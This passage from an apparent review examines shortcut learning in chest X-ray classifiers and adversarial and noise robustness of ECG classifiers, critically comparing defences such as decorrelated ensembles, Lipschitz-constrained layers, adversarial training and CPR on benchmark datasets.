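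These maps are encouraging, but they may reflect how a model responds to small changes more than which objects it relies on. A bright marker can strongly influence a prediction even if changing one of its pixels by a grey level has no effect. Random speckle in an ordinary model's map can also hide a sensible focus on the lungs. A direct test would be to remove the shortcut and measure how much accuracy falls.

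Mai and Hall's additional experiments, which used random noise rather than adversarial training, show that shortcuts can be hard to remove. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays in the training set came from unrelated hospital networks, a classifier could separate the diseases by recognising the source. Noise still improved accuracy on outside data, but it remained far lower than on familiar data. Mai and Hall conclude that the choice of training sources matters at least as much as the noise.

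Existing data would allow a direct test of whether adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) provides non-expert labels showing which X-rays of collapsed lungs in part of the CheXpert collection contain a drain. Researchers could train one classifier normally and another adversarially on the same X-rays, then measure how well each distinguishes healthy patients from patients with a collapsed lung and a drain, and from patients with a collapsed lung but no drain. A wider gap between the two scores for the adversarially trained classifier would mean that adversarial training had increased its reliance on the drain.

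## Experiments with robust training on electrocardiograms

Making ECG models harder to attack has lowered their standard accuracy by between almost zero and 22 percentage points. Some of the defences are probably weaker than reported, because they were tested with attacks that were weak or ignored part of the defence. Only one of four such experiments tested its model on recordings from a different source, and the defence made almost no difference to accuracy on unaltered tracings there.

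### Three networks that rely on different features

An ensemble is a group of networks that classify the same input and average their probabilities. It offers little protection if all the networks have learned the same non-robust features, because one perturbation can then make them all misclassify the input. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) tried two ways of making three networks differ in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

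Decorrelation trains the networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of an earlier network. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the formula explains, the loss is essentially

$$-\ln p_y \;-\; \lambda \ln(1-R^2),$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.2. The penalty is zero when the features are unrelated and grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. Fourier partitioning gives one network the whole tracing and splits its frequencies between the other two.

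For comparison, Wiedeman and Wang gave an ordinary ensemble extra adversarial training with PGD. They used the single-lead recordings that Han and colleagues had attacked, and 12-lead recordings with nine possible diagnoses from CPSC2018, a Chinese competition. The table gives accuracy on unaltered tracings, then under PGD with a smaller and a larger budget. The budgets were 10 (the limit Han and colleagues used) and 50 for the single-lead recordings, and 0.025 and 0.05 for the 12-lead recordings, which were scaled to run from −1 to 1.

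| Ensemble | Single lead | 12 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% / 66.8% / 2.8% | 80.3% / 33.0% / 13.5% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% / 68.2% / 15.1% | 79.7% / 28.8% / 13.3% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% / 59.0% / 5.6% | 80.3% / 24.4% / 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% / 78.6% / 53.3% | 58.4% / 40.4% / 21.8% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% / 76.8% / 58.6% | 58.1% / 45.9% / 34.0% |

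Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by half a point on single-lead recordings but by 22 points on 12-lead ones. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small for the larger input. Training the 12-lead networks against a much more damaging attack may also have contributed. The training budget was 10 for single-lead recordings and 0.025 for 12-lead ones, and attacks of those sizes left the ordinary ensemble with 67% and 33% accuracy respectively.

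Decorrelation and partitioning barely changed standard accuracy, but together they made accuracy under attack worse in most of these tests. Their benefit was a better warning signal. The ensemble's uncertainty is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_k$ is the list of probabilities from network $k$ and $\bar p$ is their average. $I$ is zero when all three networks give the same probabilities and large when they are confident of different answers. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often an ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over possible cut-offs for "certain". On single-lead recordings under PGD with a budget of 50, this was 68% for the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble, 57% for the adversarially trained one and 17% for the ordinary one. A hospital could send the uncertain tracings to a cardiologist.

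To account for the ensemble, the attack switched to a different network at each step, but it ran for only 20 steps and so targeted each network six or seven times. This may help explain why the ordinary ensemble kept 69% accuracy under the smooth attack at Han and colleagues' limit, whereas their single network fell to roughly 23% after a longer attack. The attack also was not designed to make the networks agree. An attacker who pushed all three towards the same wrong diagnosis might produce an error without a warning. All the test recordings came from the same two collections as the training data.

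### Limiting how fast the output can change

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who attacked ECGs. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(v)-f(v')| \le L\,\|v-v'\|_\infty$$

for all inputs $v$ and $v'$, so a small $L$ means that the output can change only slowly. They replaced the final layer of a network with several layers of units that each compute a distance:

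$$u(v) = \|v-w\|_\infty + b.$$

Here $v$ is the list of features from the earlier layers, and the network learns $w$ and $b$. If no feature changes by more than $r$, no unit's output changes by more than $r$ either, so $L$ is 1. A class whose score exceeds all the others by more than $2r$ therefore keeps the highest score.

This guarantee applies to changes in the features, but the layers that compute the features from the ECG have no such limit, so a tiny change in voltage could still change $v$ a great deal. The team therefore also used adversarial training and added a module that reduces features that matter little for the predicted class. The table gives the finished network's accuracy on 450 CPSC2018 recordings, again scaled from −1 to 1.

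| Test | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 84.9% |
| White noise | 0.01 | 84.9% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 84.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 74.7% |
| Smooth attack | 0.1 | 86.4% |
| Momentum attack | 0.01 | 61.3% |

The momentum attack is closely related to PGD but also uses the gradients from earlier steps. Every tracing it produced was within the budget of 0.01, so PGD could in principle have found them too. The network's true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 61.3% at a budget of 0.01 or above, and the PGD figures are far too high. The smooth attack even left accuracy slightly higher than on unaltered tracings, a sign that its search had failed.

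The distance units may be the reason. Each responds only to the feature that differs most from $w$, so its gradient is zero for all other features and gives an attack little information. Chen, Si and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to account for this.

They do not report standard accuracy for the same network without its defences, so the defences' effect on it is unknown. On single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, their network was 92.4% accurate, while they cite 98.1% and 99.4% for other teams' models with five classes. This suggests that the defences reduce accuracy, but the models differ in other ways too. They tested only on data from the same sources as the training data.

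### Borderline tracings from children

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* uses adversarial training for a different purpose, to help hospitals that have few labelled ECGs. The network is trained to detect a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in children, many of whom have congenital heart disease. The labels come from ultrasound measurements of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat.

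In each round of training, the method calculates the entropy $H(p)$ of the network's prediction for every tracing and keeps the 30% with the highest values, which are the borderline cases. It then runs 20 steps of PGD on a compressed form of those tracings and trains the network on the results.

The researchers trained networks on 124,265 ECGs from one US children's hospital and tested them on 54,230 from other patients there. To imitate a small hospital, they also trained on a random 10% of the training data. This lowered the ordinary network's AUROC for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less from 0.94 to 0.88. With adversarial training, the network trained on 10% of the data came within 0.03 of the one trained on all of it. Among children with pacemakers, AUROC for detecting an ejection fraction of 30% or less rose from 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary network trained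 on all the data. With the full training set, adversarial training made little difference.

This supports Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can improve standard accuracy when data are scarce. The method's two new features, attacking only borderline tracings and altering the compressed form of the signal, both seem to help. The pacemaker figure was 0.65 when the method attacked all tracings, and 0.63 when it altered the raw signal. But the confidence intervals come from resampling the test cases, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which could be large with so few pacemaker patients.

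The experiment provides little evidence about the trade-off. The paper reports no accuracy under attack, so the network may not have become robust at all. A small sample from one hospital also isn't a substitute for data from another, since the machines and medical practices stay the same.

### Separating the heartbeat from the background

*CPR*, by the developers of the SCAR attack, tries to make a network ignore everything in the tracing except the P wave, the spike and the T wave. One part of the network produces features $z_c$ for the waves and another produces features $z_s$ for the background. A decoder $D$ then has to rebuild the tracing $x$ from them, with the loss

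$$\|(x-D(z_c,z_s))\odot M\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|(x-D(0,z_s))\odot(1-M)\|_2^2.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at samples that belong to the waves and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies sample by sample. The second term trains $z_s$ to rebuild the background alone, so $z_c$ does not have to encode it. Training also combines the waves of one tracing with the background of another and penalises any resulting change in $z_c$. A further term penalises changes in $z_c$ under a one-step attack, so CPR itself includes a form of adversarial training.

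The table gives F1 scores with and without the smooth attack. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of positive predictions that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1. All the models were trained on the PTB-XL dataset, and two were also tested on the Chapman-Shaoxing dataset without further training.

| Method | PTB-XL, unaltered | PTB-XL, attacked | Chapman, unaltered | Chapman, attacked |
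|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.392 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.541 | 0.437 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | not tested | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 | not tested | not tested |

Adversarial training gave the best protection on PTB-XL, with almost no loss of accuracy. *CPR* objects that it takes too much computation, but a developer needs to do that computation only once, before the model is in use. Adversarial training did have an advantage, because the model was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test.

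CPR comes with a proof that an ideal encoder ignores any change outside the mask, but the proof covers only a linear encoder trained solely to rebuild the waves. It doesn't cover changes to the waves themselves, which a smooth attack can also make. The paper doesn't state the attack budget for its main comparison or describe an attack adapted to the defence, so the 0.632 may be too high.

Of these four experiments, only CPR's measured standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and accuracy under site shift on the same model. Both networks lost about 0.25 on the unaltered Chapman recordings, though some of that loss may come from differences in how the two collections define their labels. CPR's advantage under attack shrank from 0.10 to 0.045. Alhamoud and colleagues found something similar on pathology slides, where robust training also failed to reduce the loss of accuracy at a new hospital.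 The CPR experiment is weak evidence for ECGs in general, however, because it covers only one pair of collections and leaves out adversarial training, the most effective defence on PTB-XL.

### Loose electrodes, drift and movement

In practice, ECG models receive noisy recordings far more often than adversarial ones. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added recorded noise from slow baseline drift, electrode movement and motion artefacts to tracings from 2,678 people. They converted each tracing into one of two kinds of image, a scalogram or an attractor, and trained a ResNet-50 on the images. A scalogram shows which frequencies are present over time, while an attractor shows the shape of the waves but leaves out the heart rate.

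Networks trained on clean tracings had F1 scores of 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors. Drift lowered these scores by less than 0.04, but the other kinds of noise lowered them by about 0.1 with scalograms and 0.2 with attractors. Networks trained on noisy tracings lost less than 0.05 when they classified clean ones. Training with realistic noise is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little performance when a developer doesn't know how clean the recordings will be.

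*TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models under artificial faults. The paper's own model, also called TRACE, divides its internal features into groups for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction, and bases each diagnosis of disease on one group. ECGFounder is a foundation model trained on more than ten million recordings. The table gives F1 scores on PTB-XL, in percent.

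| Model | Clean | Random noise | Drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

ECGFounder's performance dropped the most under random noise and the least under drift, so models can't be ranked on a single scale of robustness to noise. Jia and colleagues added the drift after the filter that would normally remove it, so the drift scores overstate the practical danger. They retrained the models for each of their three collections, so their tests don't measure site shift.

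Neither noise study included an adversarial attack. Venton and colleagues suggest that imperceptible changes to an ECG would have little effect on their images, but they didn't test this, and an attacker could compute gradients through the conversion to a scalogram. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks can differ widely. White noise of size 0.01 did no harm to Chen, Si and colleagues' network, but the momentum attack of the same size lowered its score by 24 points. These experiments didn't test whether adversarial training helps ECG models handle ordinary noise, as it did for most kinds of medical image in the study by Mouton's team.

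### Could coarse features serve both aims?

Han and colleagues proposed two ways to make ECG models both harder to attack and more accurate on new data, but tested neither. They suggested building coarse features into networks or training networks to prefer them. These features, such as the interval between R peaks and the shape of the P wave, change little under small perturbations. The group argued that people are hard to mislead because they rely on such features, and that the features generalise better to new settings.

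The argument about attacks is convincing for heart rhythm. At 300 samples per second, moving two neighbouring R peaks by one sample each in opposite directions changes the interval between them by less than 7 milliseconds, which is under 1% of the interval at 75 beats a minute. A perturbation a hundredth of the height of an R peak can't easily change the interval by more than that, unless it causes errors in the software that finds the peaks.

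The claim about new data is less certain, because software has to measure the coarse features and can get them wrong. *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies each heartbeat in a 10-second tracing. If its average confidence is too low, it measures features such as R-R intervals and classifies the beats again. The model doesn't use these measurements every time, because they may add nothing on easy tracings and can mislead it on noisy ones. A new device that records more noise could therefore make coarse features less dependable.

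None of the experiments described here tests Han and colleagues' idea directly, though a few results bear on it. Venton and colleagues' scalograms, which keep the heart rate, withstood noise better than the attractors, which discard it, but the two kinds of image differ in many other ways. TRACE has medical knowledge built into its structure, yet it performed almost as well when Jia and colleagues shuffled which group of features served which diagnosis. Its resistance to noise is therefore weak evidence that this knowledge helps. Wiedeman and Wang trained networks on separate frequency bands but reported results only for the whole ensemble, so their experiment can't show whether the network trained on the lower frequencies was harder to attack.

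Coarse features are also unlikely to be enough for every task. A cardiologist can recognise atrial fibrillation from the R-R intervals and P waves, but has no comparable marker for estimating a child's ejection fraction from an ECG. A network limited to the features that people use would probably lose much of its ability to detect a low ejection fraction.
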